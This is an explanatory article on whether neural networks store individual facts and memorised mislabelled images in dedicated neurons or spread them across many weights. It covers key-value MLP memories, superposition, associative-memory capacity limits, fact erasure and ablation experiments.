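# Dedicated and distributed storage of individual associations in neural networks

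## What it means for an association to have its own neurons

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. In the process, the network learns individual associations. An association is a single learned link from an input to an output, such as from "capital of Ireland" to "Dublin", from a caption to one particular photograph, or from a picture of a cat to the wrong label it was given. A large language model holds a great many associations but contains no list of them, only the weights and the arithmetic that applies them to each input.

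Where an association is stored in the weights matters to anyone who wants to correct a fact, delete private data, or find out whether a model has stored something it shouldn't. If "Dublin" depends on a handful of neurons that do nothing else, an engineer can in principle change those neurons without affecting other facts. Changing it could damage other facts if it depends on thousands of neurons that they also use.

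### Keys and values

Much of the research on this question concerns the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). Attention blocks move information between the tokens' vectors. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which alternate with the attention blocks, process each token's vector separately and hold about two-thirds of the parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed interpreting each MLP block as a memory made of keys and values.

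An MLP block has two layers of weights with a row of hidden units, the neurons, between them. Write $x$ for the incoming vector. Neuron $i$ has a list of input weights $k_i$, its key, and a list of output weights $v_i$, its value. The block takes the dot product $x \cdot k_i$, which is large when $x$ points the same way as the key, and passes it through a simple non-linear function $f$. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and it scales the value:

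$$\text{contribution of neuron } i = f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The output of the block is the sum over all its neurons plus a constant vector $b$:

$$y = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

Given the text "The capital of Ireland is", a neuron whose key matches that context would switch on and add a vector that favours "Dublin". A block typically has four times as many neurons as $x$ has entries, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

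The block then adds $y$ to the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores each token $t$ in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the stream with an output vector $e_t$. Because the stream is a sum, neuron $i$ directly contributes $f(x \cdot k_i)\,(v_i \cdot e_{\text{Dublin}})$ to the score of "Dublin". This formula leaves out some rescaling steps and any effect the neuron has through later layers, which can be large.

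Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron responded both to text that ended in the word "press" and to text about the news media.

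The same model showed little evidence of having one neuron per answer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. When a neuron's top token did match the block's, the token was often a very common word such as "the", or the input was only a few tokens long, so Geva and colleagues suspected that very common patterns may be stored in single neurons. If the activation figures hold for the average input, then the average neuron is active on 10% to 50% of all inputs. Many of those activations may be too weak to matter, but a neuron that fires only for Dublin would be rare in such a model.

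### Four neurons and three facts

Storage is dedicated when an association has one or a few neurons that serve it and little else. It is distributed when the association depends on many neurons or weights that also serve other associations. Real cases can fall anywhere between these two extremes.

People also confuse three questions: how many neurons respond when the model recalls an association, how many of those neurons the model needs, and how many other associations each one serves. An invented block of four neurons and three facts shows that the answers can differ. Each entry below is the amount a neuron adds to the right answer's score on the matching prompt. The model gives the right answer if the total reaches 2.

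| Fact | A | B | C | D | Total | Neurons that respond | Neurons whose loss alone breaks the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland → Dublin | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 (A) |
| Norway → Oslo | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Peru → Lima | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 (B and D) |

Two neurons respond to each fact, but the facts differ in which neurons they need. Dublin needs only A, because its score is still 3 without D. Oslo is still recalled if B or C alone is removed. Lima needs both B and D. A and C each respond to one fact, while B and D each respond to two.

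Neuron A is what most people mean when they say a fact has its own neuron. Neuron C is odder because it supports only Oslo, yet the model can recall Oslo without it. Deleting Oslo by switching off neurons requires switching off both B and C, which also deletes Lima.

### More features than neurons

Neuron B in the table is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. The mixture can be stranger in real models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

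Part of the reason is that a layer may have too few neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is about Ireland". If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature activates at least one neuron, then at least one neuron must be activated by more than one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this pigeonhole argument. Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons, along overlapping directions.

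In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

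This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature also registers at about 0.31 of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. The two farther features receive a negative signal, which ReLU sets to zero. The network can filter out a small false signal as long as few features are active at once. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so larger spaces can fit far more directions per dimension than the pentagon does.

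Individual facts look like good candidates for superposition, since almost no text involves any given fact, such as the capital of Peru. *From Approximation to Emergence* says more generally that rare features suit superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Applying this to language models remains an extrapolation, and Elhage and colleagues themselves said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers have directly measured how many facts small networks of a given size can hold, but that is a separate question.

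A fact can also involve several neurons without superposition. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes the two cases using coloured shapes. One network might have a neuron for red and a neuron for circle, and represent a red circle by activating both, which Olah calls composition. Another might assign each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern over four neurons, which allows 16 patterns but leaves no neuron with an interpretable meaning. Both codes are "distributed", but losing a neuron affects them differently. With composition, losing the "red" neuron damages every red shape and nothing else. "Capital of Ireland" could work the same way, through one neuron for Ireland and one for capitals. Both neurons would be easy to interpret, but neither would be specific to that fact.

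### Neurons, directions, weights and layers

Two facts can have separate directions in activation space even when they share all their neurons. Suppose both facts use the same four neurons, and measure each activation relative to its average, so that it can be negative. The first fact produces the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) and the second produces (1, −1, 1, −1). Every neuron responds equally strongly to both facts, so each fact is distributed across all four and neither has a neuron of its own. But the dot product of the two patterns is zero, so an experimenter who subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the first pattern will erase the first fact and leave the second unchanged.

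*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of the units chosen for causal experiments, points out that researchers can test neurons one at a time but cannot test every direction, because there are infinitely many. A direction is a weighted sum of activations, and its coefficients are not part of the original model. Researchers have to learn them, usually by training a second model on the first model's activations, and this training can introduce errors.

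The neuron is a sensible unit in only some parts of a network. An MLP block applies its non-linear function to each hidden unit separately, which gives features some reason to align with individual units. The residual stream has no such step. If one rotated the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect a fact to correspond to a single coordinate of the stream.

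Layers are a coarser unit of analysis than neurons. A fact may depend on a single MLP block and still involve thousands of neurons within it. Testing whole layers takes little compute, but as Mueller and colleagues note, each layer carries many features, so intervening on it often has side effects.

Editing weights can separate facts that switching off whole neurons cannot. In the toy table, neuron B's value must contain a part that favours Oslo and a part that favours Lima. If the output vectors of the two cities are close to perpendicular, an engineer can delete Oslo and keep Lima by erasing the Oslo part of B's value and switching off C. Whether a fact is entangled or separable therefore depends on the unit, so anyone who calls a fact "local" has to say which unit they mean.

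### Necessity, sufficiency and selectivity

Three tests bear on whether a chosen unit stores an association. The test of necessity removes the unit and checks whether the association goes. Researchers usually do this by ablation: they set the neuron's activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other prompt. Mueller and colleagues write the result as an indirect effect,

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

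where $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer, $z_1$ is the activation that the neuron has on input $x$, and $z_2$ is the one that the experimenter puts in its place. Zeroing neuron A on the Ireland prompt takes the score of Dublin from 4 to 1, an indirect effect of 3.

The test of sufficiency is whether activating the unit alone produces the answer. A passes for Dublin, and B and C each pass for Oslo, but neither B nor D can produce Lima alone. The test of selectivity is whether other associations stay intact when the unit is zeroed. A passes again, but B fails as a neuron for Oslo because zeroing it makes the model lose Lima and not Oslo.

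One test is seldom enough to show that an association has its own neurons. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010) gives the example of the retina, which a person needs to recognise an object by sight but which cannot recognise the object alone. A language model presumably has counterparts, such as early neurons that register the word "Ireland". Ablating them would spoil the answer about Dublin and every other answer about Ireland.

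Redundancy, the presence of several routes to the same answer, can defeat the test of necessity. If an experimenter ablates one neuron at a time and checks only the final answer, the model will still answer Oslo every time, and the experimenter may conclude that no neuron stores the association. Measuring the score would prevent this mistake here, because it drops from 4 to 2. Redundancy is harder to detect when the second route becomes active only after the first is removed. Researchers have seen this in attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, where ablating one head leads others to compensate. Mueller and colleagues leave open how common it is in MLP blocks. Such a backup has no indirect effect in the intact model, so a search through single units will miss it.

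Ablating neurons in groups is the obvious remedy, but the number of groups quickly becomes unmanageable. A single layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 8.4 million pairs. When a single neuron fails a test of necessity, this therefore shows only that the model can work without it. This is a problem for deletion, because the model may still be able to retrieve the information by another route.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

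Neuroscientists had much the same argument about brains. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one specific, meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the name to a comic story by Jerry Lettvin, in which a surgeon removes some 18,000 "mother" neurons from a patient, who afterwards remembers his father but not his mother. Most researchers came to prefer codes in which a pattern over many cells represents each thing. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that they had dismissed grandmother cells too soon. He restates his claim, which covers only familiar things, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, where he says that a single neuron responds most strongly to one familiar category and more weakly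 to similar ones, and that recognition occurs when the neuron's firing passes a threshold.

Plaut and McClelland replied that a code is local or distributed only relative to a set of things. In a reading model with one unit per letter and one per word, the letter units are local for letters and distributed for words. They also distinguished activity from knowledge. If the unit for "time" is removed, that model no longer treats "time" as a word, so the knowledge is local, but recordings of which units respond would not show this. They also doubted that anyone could say what counts as one thing, and asked whether every tulip or slice of toast gets its own neuron. Bowers answered that only things a person can identify need one, and that a general tulip neuron would be enough for the rest. The toast objection has less force against a fact with a single right answer, like the capital of Ireland,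 but someone still has to decide whether "Dublin is the capital of" is the same association or a second one.

*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes a neuron that responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 other pictures. But sessions used only about 100 pictures, too small a sample to show that the neuron responded only to her. Statistical estimates suggested that such a neuron might respond to between 50 and 150 people or objects in all. Rey and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, partly because the pictures showed things that mattered to the patient.

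Testing neurons on a small sample can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how many are selective. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin discuss a fully distributed memory model in which each neuron responds to 5% of people. If the model is shown ten people and responses are independent, nearly four in five of the neurons that respond at all will respond to exactly one person. Truly selective cells, however, mostly stay silent during an experiment and go uncounted. Even a correct count of responses may not show whether a unit is dedicated to one item. In *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, Bowers (2017) reports tests on a model of reading built with one unit for each of about 30,000 words. Each unit responded to roughly 50 words, and the unit for DOG also responded to LOG and FOG.

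Artificial networks remove some of these obstacles because an experimenter can record every unit and switch off any of them. But nobody can test every input, so a neuron that looks dedicated to one association across a thousand prompts may still help store another fact that none of them mentions.

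## Small networks whose stored facts can be counted

Small networks are the easiest to use for studying how storage is divided, because researchers choose the facts and can calculate how many the network can store.

In the usual set-up, fact $i$ links a key $k_i$, representing the question, to a value $v_i$, representing the answer. Both are vectors with $d$ entries. As in a transformer, each candidate answer's score is a dot product, in this case of the network's output for the key and the answer's value. The network has stored the fact if the right answer scores highest. Keys and values here are random vectors of length 1, and the worked examples use $d = 1{,}000$. Random vectors with this many entries are almost perpendicular. The dot product of two of them averages zero, and its size is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.03.

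### One neuron for each fact

The dedicated design gives fact $i$ its own hidden neuron, with $k_i$ as its input weights and $v_i$ as its output weights. The neuron outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold of 0.5. When the network receives the key $k_j$, neuron $j$ receives 1 and the others receive about 0.03. The largest overlap between any two of 10,000 random keys should be only about 0.2, so only neuron $j$ fires, and the network outputs $v_j$. An engineer can delete a fact by deleting its neuron. This design uses $2d$ weights per fact, or 20 million weights for 10,000 facts.

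Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, built a network that stores facts with three parts: a subject, a relation and an answer. Given any two parts, the network has to supply the third. Each subject–answer pair gets three neurons, one for each part that might be missing. For Jack and Boston, the neuron that supplies the answer has input weights that match "Jack" and every relation linking Jack to Boston, and it squares its input. Given "Jack" and "was born in", it matches both, so its activation is $2^2 = 4$. Neurons that match only one of the two have an activation of 1, and these add up to a score of at most 2 for any wrong answer.

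All facts that link the same subject and answer share the same three neurons. If Jack was born in Boston and also worked there, switching off those neurons deletes both facts. The construction provides three neurons for every possible pair, so with 1,000 subjects, 1,000 answers and 10 relations, it uses three million neurons to store 10,000 facts. Huang and colleagues chose this design because it simplified their later proofs, and they note that a much smaller store is possible if the vectors need not be exactly perpendicular.

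### All the facts in one matrix

The distributed design has no hidden neurons at all, only a $d \times d$ matrix of weights:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^\top$$

Each product $v_i k_i^\top$ is a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th entry of $v_i$ times the $b$-th entry of $k_i$, so every fact contributes to every weight. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to work by Teuvo Kohonen in 1972. Others call it a Hebbian memory.

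To recall fact $j$, multiply the matrix by its key:

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The right answer comes back at full strength because $k_j \cdot k_j = 1$. Every other fact adds a faint copy of its own answer, with a strength of about 0.03 and a random sign. One faint copy does no harm, but there are $N - 1$ of them. Their effect on the score of a wrong answer $m$ is

$$v_m \cdot W k_j = v_m \cdot v_j + k_m \cdot k_j + \sum_{i \neq j, m} (v_m \cdot v_i)(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

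The first two terms are each about $1/\sqrt{d}$ and do not grow with the number of facts. The sum has almost $N$ terms. Each is the product of two numbers of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it is about $1/d$. Because the signs are random, the terms partly cancel and the sum grows with $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $N$. A wrong answer's score therefore has a spread of about $\sqrt{N}/d$ around zero, and the right answer's score has the same spread around 1.

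The right answer has to score higher than every wrong one. The largest of $N$ draws from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 facts, the spread is 0.1 and the largest wrong score is about 0.43, well below the right answer's score of about 1. Barnfield and colleagues give a rough estimate, $N^2 e^{-d^2/4N}$, of the chance that at least one fact fails, which here is about 0.1%. With 100,000 facts, the spread is 0.32, the largest wrong score is about 1.5, and most recalls fail.

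So one million weights hold 10,000 facts, whereas storing them with one neuron per fact would take 20 million. Fewer weights are enough because the matrix allows some interference between facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a matrix can store only $d$ facts, or 1,000 here, if each key and value has its own coordinate.

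A matrix can still hold a fact that it fails to recall. In the overloaded matrix with 100,000 facts, the right answer still scores about 1, while a typical wrong answer scores within 0.32 of zero, so the right answer beats about 99% of its competitors on average. A test that checks only the top answer would miss the fact, which can be found by looking at the ranking.

### Subtracting a fact

Since $W$ is a sum, anyone who knows one of its terms can take that term out:

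$$W' = W - v_j k_j^\top$$

Every weight may change, but $W'$ is exactly the matrix the builder would have made without fact $j$, so distributed storage does not by itself prevent deletion. If the fact is that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, Dublin's score on that question drops from about 1 to noise around 0. The other facts lose only the faint copy of Dublin that interfered with them, which changes the scores of their right answers by about 0.001.

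The eraser needs to know the key, the value, how strongly the builder stored the pair, and that the weights are a plain sum. If the eraser's guess at the key is 60 degrees off, the edit removes only half of Dublin's score, and the remaining 0.5 is usually still enough to outscore the other answers among 10,000 facts. If the builder also stored a paraphrase of the question under a separate key, that second copy remains after the edit.

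In *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) tested erasing facts by subtraction in a small text model with a "notebook", a vector of 2,048 numbers to which the model adds associations as it reads. With five facts in the notebook, the model got 82.5% of the answer characters right. After Fountzoulas subtracted one fact, accuracy was 4.3% on that fact, close to the 3.8% expected by chance, and 84.1% on the other four. Conditions were favourable because the notebook's keys are fixed and the stored vectors could be recomputed from the text. There is no equivalent way to work out what to subtract from trained weights.

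Another method needs the key but not the value. *Stiefel-Projected 4D Tucker Fast-Weight Memory* (2026) gives the general form, which for a single key of length 1 is

$$W' = W(I - k_j k_j^\top)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The output for $k_j$ becomes exactly zero, and the output for any input perpendicular to $k_j$ stays the same. But 10,000 keys cannot all be perpendicular in 1,000 dimensions, so each erasure also takes a little from the facts that remain. Erasing 500 random keys this way removes half of the dimensions and roughly halves the right answers' scores for all the other facts. Erasing 1,000 leaves a matrix of zeros. Subtraction could remove the same 1,000 facts and leave the other 9,000 working. In Fountzoulas's notebook, erasing by key alone is no use even once, because the mathematics of its keys makes erasing along one of them the same as weakening every fact slightly.

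### How many facts fit

Nichani and colleagues proved that the plain sum recalls all $N$ facts with high probability once $d^2$ exceeds $N$ times some power of $\log N$. Capacity therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. Barnfield and colleagues have since found the exact limit for large networks. If

$$\frac{d^2}{N \ln N} > 2$$

some matrix recalls every fact, and if the ratio is below 2 no matrix does, however cleverly anyone chooses it. The plain sum is sure to work only when the ratio exceeds 8. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the same limit of 2 using statistical physics, for a simplified problem in which each question has its own set of wrong answers.

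For $d = 1{,}000$, these ratios give a limit of about 13,000 facts for the plain sum and 46,000 for the best matrix. The formulas describe very large networks, and small ones store somewhat more facts than they predict. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the limit for the best matrix to about 67,000.

| Facts ($d = 1{,}000$) | Spread of a wrong score | Largest wrong score | Plain sum | Best matrix |
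|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.43 | recalls all | recalls all |
| 30,000 | 0.17 | 0.79 | recalls most | recalls all |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1.5 | fails on most | cannot recall all |

The matrix in Barnfield and colleagues' proof is a mixed design. They reserve a small share of the dimensions and store all the facts as a plain sum in the rest. For a few facts, the correct answer then scores barely higher than the alternatives, or lower. Only those facts get an extra term in the reserved dimensions, which therefore hold far fewer facts than the rest.

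A matrix of this size can store far more facts if the right answer does not have to rank first. According to the formula that Barnfield and colleagues derive for ranked lists, it could keep the right answer in the top tenth of candidates for almost all of a set of nearly 250,000 facts.

Hidden neurons raise the capacity further. Nichani and colleagues showed that a block with $m$ neurons, and so $2md$ weights, can store a number of facts nearly proportional to $md$. Their construction gives the neurons random input weights, so no neuron is tuned to any fact. The output weights of each neuron are then a mixture of all the answers, weighted by how the neuron responds to each key. Together the neurons approximate

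$$\sum_i (k_i \cdot k_j)^p\, v_i$$

for some whole number $p$. The power suppresses interference: with $p = 2$, an overlap of 0.03 shrinks to about 0.001 while an exact match stays at 1. This is a network with plenty of neurons in which none belongs to any fact.

Raising overlaps to a power helps more or less depending on how similar the keys are, and real questions often resemble each other. Without the power, a fact whose key has an overlap of 0.5 with the query adds its answer at half strength. *Stiefel-Projected 4D Tucker Fast-Weight Memory* reports that with distractors this similar, recall from an ordinary matrix memory fell to zero at 1,024 facts. Cubing the overlaps reduces 0.5 to 0.125, but reduces a slightly imperfect match of 0.95 only to 0.86.

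To store $N$ facts, each with $M$ equally likely answers, any network needs at least $N \log_2 M$ bits, which is about 133,000 bits for 10,000 facts with 10,000 possible answers. Some high capacity figures are possible only because the stored items are alike. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes older memory networks in which each recall strongly activates one hidden neuron and suppresses the rest, so there is one memory per neuron. Its new design keeps several neurons active, and a network with 50 hidden neurons stored 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with high recall accuracy. If each neuron connects to all 784 pixels, the network has about 39,000 weights, fewer than one per image. It must be relying on what the digits have in common, and it could not store 60,000 unrelated facts this way.

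The construction in *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to the theoretical optimum. Each hidden neuron multiplies two random projections of the key, which in effect squares the overlaps between keys. For random keys and values, the number of weights needed to store $F$ facts is proportional to $F \log F$, the same growth as the information limit. The construction needs more weights when keys or values cluster together. Garcia and colleagues also argue that accounts in which each neuron stores one fact fail to explain how efficiently language models store facts.

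### What trained networks do

A construction proves that some set of weights would work, but training might find a different one. Nichani and colleagues note that a single step of gradient descent, the standard training method, produces exactly the plain-sum matrix under one simple objective. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices for longer under the usual objective and found that they stored far more facts than the plain sum.

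The scores suggest why. In the plain sum, the right answers' scores vary widely, so some are far above the largest wrong score and others are below it. In the trained matrices, wrong scores still followed a bell curve, but training had pushed the right scores just above the largest wrong one, and little capacity went into making the margin larger than necessary.

A trained matrix of this kind is not the plain sum, so subtracting $v_j k_j^\top$ does not give the matrix that training would have produced without fact $j$. Subtracting some multiple of that product can still lower Dublin's score, but the right multiple has to be calculated, and the other facts have less margin for error.

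Networks with hidden neurons show the same efficiency. Nichani and colleagues trained blocks of many sizes and recorded the largest set of facts that each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The size of this set grew with $md$, as their theory predicted. Garcia and colleagues found that their best constructed network needed about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained network to store the same number of facts. Inside a one-layer transformer, it needed at most three times as many. The construction from Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many weights as Garcia and colleagues' best construction.

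In one experiment, Garcia and colleagues trained blocks with 16 to 256 hidden neurons on 2,048 random facts, and the wider blocks stored all of them. With 256 neurons, there are eight facts per neuron and, in this design, 48 weights per fact. Most facts in such a block therefore cannot have a neuron to themselves, although an occasional neuron could still serve only one fact.

The same experiment showed that a block can store a fact without the transformer being able to use it. When Garcia and colleagues placed the blocks inside a transformer, some that recalled every fact from the exact key still gave wrong answers. The attention layer delivered a slightly noisy key, and the correct answers did not score far enough above the alternatives to tolerate the noise.

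The same facts are also hard to store in both trained and constructed networks. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) defined a measure of how distinguishable the vectors of the most easily confused answers are. For both kinds of network, it accounted for more than 97% of the variation in how large the network had to be. This is good evidence that the same limits apply to both, but it doesn't show that their neurons are arranged in the same way.

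*MLPs are Hebbians* proves that, under a mild condition, any MLP block can be rewritten exactly as a sum with one term for each stored example. But each term also depends on the statistics of all the examples, so an engineer could not remove the terms one at a time as separate objects. *AI Engram* (2026) proposes splitting trained weights in a similar way. Its method gives each concept a share that depends on the covariance of its inputs (how they vary together), then subtracts the shares of unwanted concepts. Each share also depends on which other concepts are on the list, so erasing a concept requires information about the concepts to keep as well as those to remove.

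In a small network, the whole fact-storing block can be replaced instead of edited. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to name the author of a given book, then swapped its fact-storing block for a new one trained on a revised list of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines changing the chosen facts, preserving the rest and handling paraphrases. The best weight-editing method they tried scored 0.550. The swap works however entangled the facts were in the old block, but it requires a complete list of the facts the new block should store.

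Facts can be stored outside the MLP neurons. In Nichani and colleagues' one-layer transformers, the number of stored facts grew with the total number of weights, and the attention matrices could store many of the facts when the MLP was small. Storage can also be unintended. Anthropic's 2023 note *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* describes training the toy networks from *Toy Models of Superposition* on small datasets. The networks that overfitted (learned their training examples instead of a general pattern) stored individual data points as overlapping directions.

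### Counting the neurons in real models

The published configurations of language models allow a rough version of this count for much larger networks. Google's 2018 model BERT-base has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 each, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 18,944 each.

| Model | MLP neurons in total |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 36,864 |
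| Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 530,432 |

There is no agreed count of the facts that any of these models stores. If every fact needed its own neuron, Llama 3.1 8B would have enough neurons for only ten facts about each of some 46,000 people, places and works, and none left for grammar, arithmetic or code. It very probably stores more than that. The argument against one neuron per fact is weaker for BERT-base, which is much smaller and may not store many more facts than its roughly 37,000 neurons.

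Storing each fact in its own neuron would also waste weights. Each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, while picking one answer out of a million takes only 20 bits. The small trained networks used 48 weights per fact, although their facts were simpler and had fewer possible answers.

This argument rules out a neuron for every fact if the model knows more facts than it has neurons, but it still allows dedicated neurons for some facts, or for entities. Ten thousand dedicated neurons would be about 2% of those in Llama 3.1 8B, and a model with spare capacity would not need to share them among facts. A single neuron for Ireland could help the model recall the country's capital, currency and neighbours, and a neuron for each of 100,000 entities would use less than a quarter of the total.

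## Mislabelled images in classifiers

Under the counting argument, a network could still reserve neurons for a few associations. It seems most likely to need them for associations that the rest of its training contradicts, such as a wrong label on an image. Suppose a researcher trains an image classifier, a network that assigns pictures to classes, on thousands of correctly labelled pictures and one picture of a cat labelled "dog". Everything the classifier learns from the other pictures favours "cat", so it can answer "dog" only by storing something about this one. The researcher also knows that the network would probably answer "cat" if it had not done so.

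Networks usually learn a mislabelled image's true class before its wrong label. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20% of the training labels were wrong. After five passes through the data, the network gave the true class for 96% of the mislabelled images and the wrong label for at most 3%. It began to learn the wrong labels after about ten passes and eventually learned nearly all of them.

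In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues used such labels to look for where a network stores them. They changed 10% of the training labels at random in three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). They trained a vision transformer and two convolutional networks, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and the output of one filter is called a channel. Most of what follows refers to channels instead of neurons.

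### Looking for a memorising layer

Many researchers believed that the last few layers memorise mislabelled images, partly because the wrong labels can be read from a network's activations only in those layers. Maini and colleagues tested this belief in three ways.

Maini and colleagues first compared gradients, the weight changes that reduce the error on a set of images. In every layer, the mislabelled images contributed about as much gradient as the correctly labelled ones, which were nine times as numerous. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, which the researchers took as a sign that learning the wrong labels interferes with learning the right ones. These results follow partly from arithmetic. The two gradients add up to the total gradient, which was much smaller than either, and two vectors with a sum that small must have similar lengths and nearly opposite directions.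 The comparison is therefore weak evidence about where the network stores the wrong labels.

Layer rewinding is a more direct test. Maini and colleagues saved the weights after every pass through the training data, then replaced one layer of the finished network with an earlier version. The network had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels by pass 30, yet rewinding a single layer to a point before then often did little damage to its memory of them. The final layers mattered little, and the layers that mattered most varied between networks and image collections. Those layers also mattered most for correctly labelled images.

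In the third experiment, they reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave almost all the wrong labels, so the other layers must have contained enough information to reproduce them. If the wrong labels had not returned, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the reset layer might have learned weights that did not work well with the other layers. For one layer of the MNIST network, accuracy on the wrong labels passed 70% during retraining and then fell below 10%.

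Most layers are therefore not individually necessary. This could be because each label is spread thinly over many layers or because the network stores more than one copy of it. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Switching off channels until the label flips

Maini and colleagues then searched for the channels behind each individual label. For image $x_i$ with training label $y_i$, the search looks for the channel whose removal should most increase

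$$\ell(x_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(x_j, y_j)$$

where $\ell$ is the network's error on an image and the sum runs over a random batch of training images. Without the second term, the search would favour channels that every image needs. It sets the chosen channel to zero and repeats until the network's answer changes. At each step it averages the network's output over five noisy copies of the image, so that it does not exploit quirks of the exact pixels.

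They ran this search on 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images. They had to remove an average of 5.1 channels to change the network's answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. The chosen channels came from several layers, and removing them did less damage to predictions on the rest of the training set when the image was mislabelled. Maini and colleagues concluded that a small number of neurons, scattered across the network, hold each memorised label. They reported these counts only for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether other architectures or datasets would show a similar ratio.

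### Fragility and storage

The search finds a small set of channels whose removal makes the network stop predicting the label. This shows that the label is fragile, but the network may have stored it in many more channels.

A wrong label can be easy to dislodge even when no channels are dedicated to it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the visible features of a mislabelled cat give "cat" a score of 10, while 50 shared channels each add 0.22 to "dog", for a total of 11. Removing any five of the 50 lowers "dog" to 9.9, and the answer changes to "cat". For a correctly labelled cat, suppose 20 channels each add 0.5 to "cat" and the runner-up class scores 2.2. Changing this answer requires removing 16 channels. The counts of five and 16 are almost exactly those that Maini and colleagues found, but here the wrong label is spread evenly over 50 channels, and removing a few is enough because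 "dog" leads by only 1 point.

The mild damage to other images is inconclusive too. Only 10% of the training images were mislabelled, so even if the chosen channels had supported every wrong label in the network, losing those labels could have lowered training accuracy by only about ten points.

There was already evidence that memorised labels are easily lost when a network is damaged. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained some networks on true labels and others on partly or fully randomised ones, then ablated units in random order. Accuracy on the training images fell faster in the networks trained on randomised labels. Adding random noise to all the units had a similar effect, so the damage did not have to target particular units. Morcos and colleagues suggested that a memorising network uses more of its capacity, which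 makes random damage more likely to affect units it relies on. However, they compared separate networks, not right and wrong labels within the same network.

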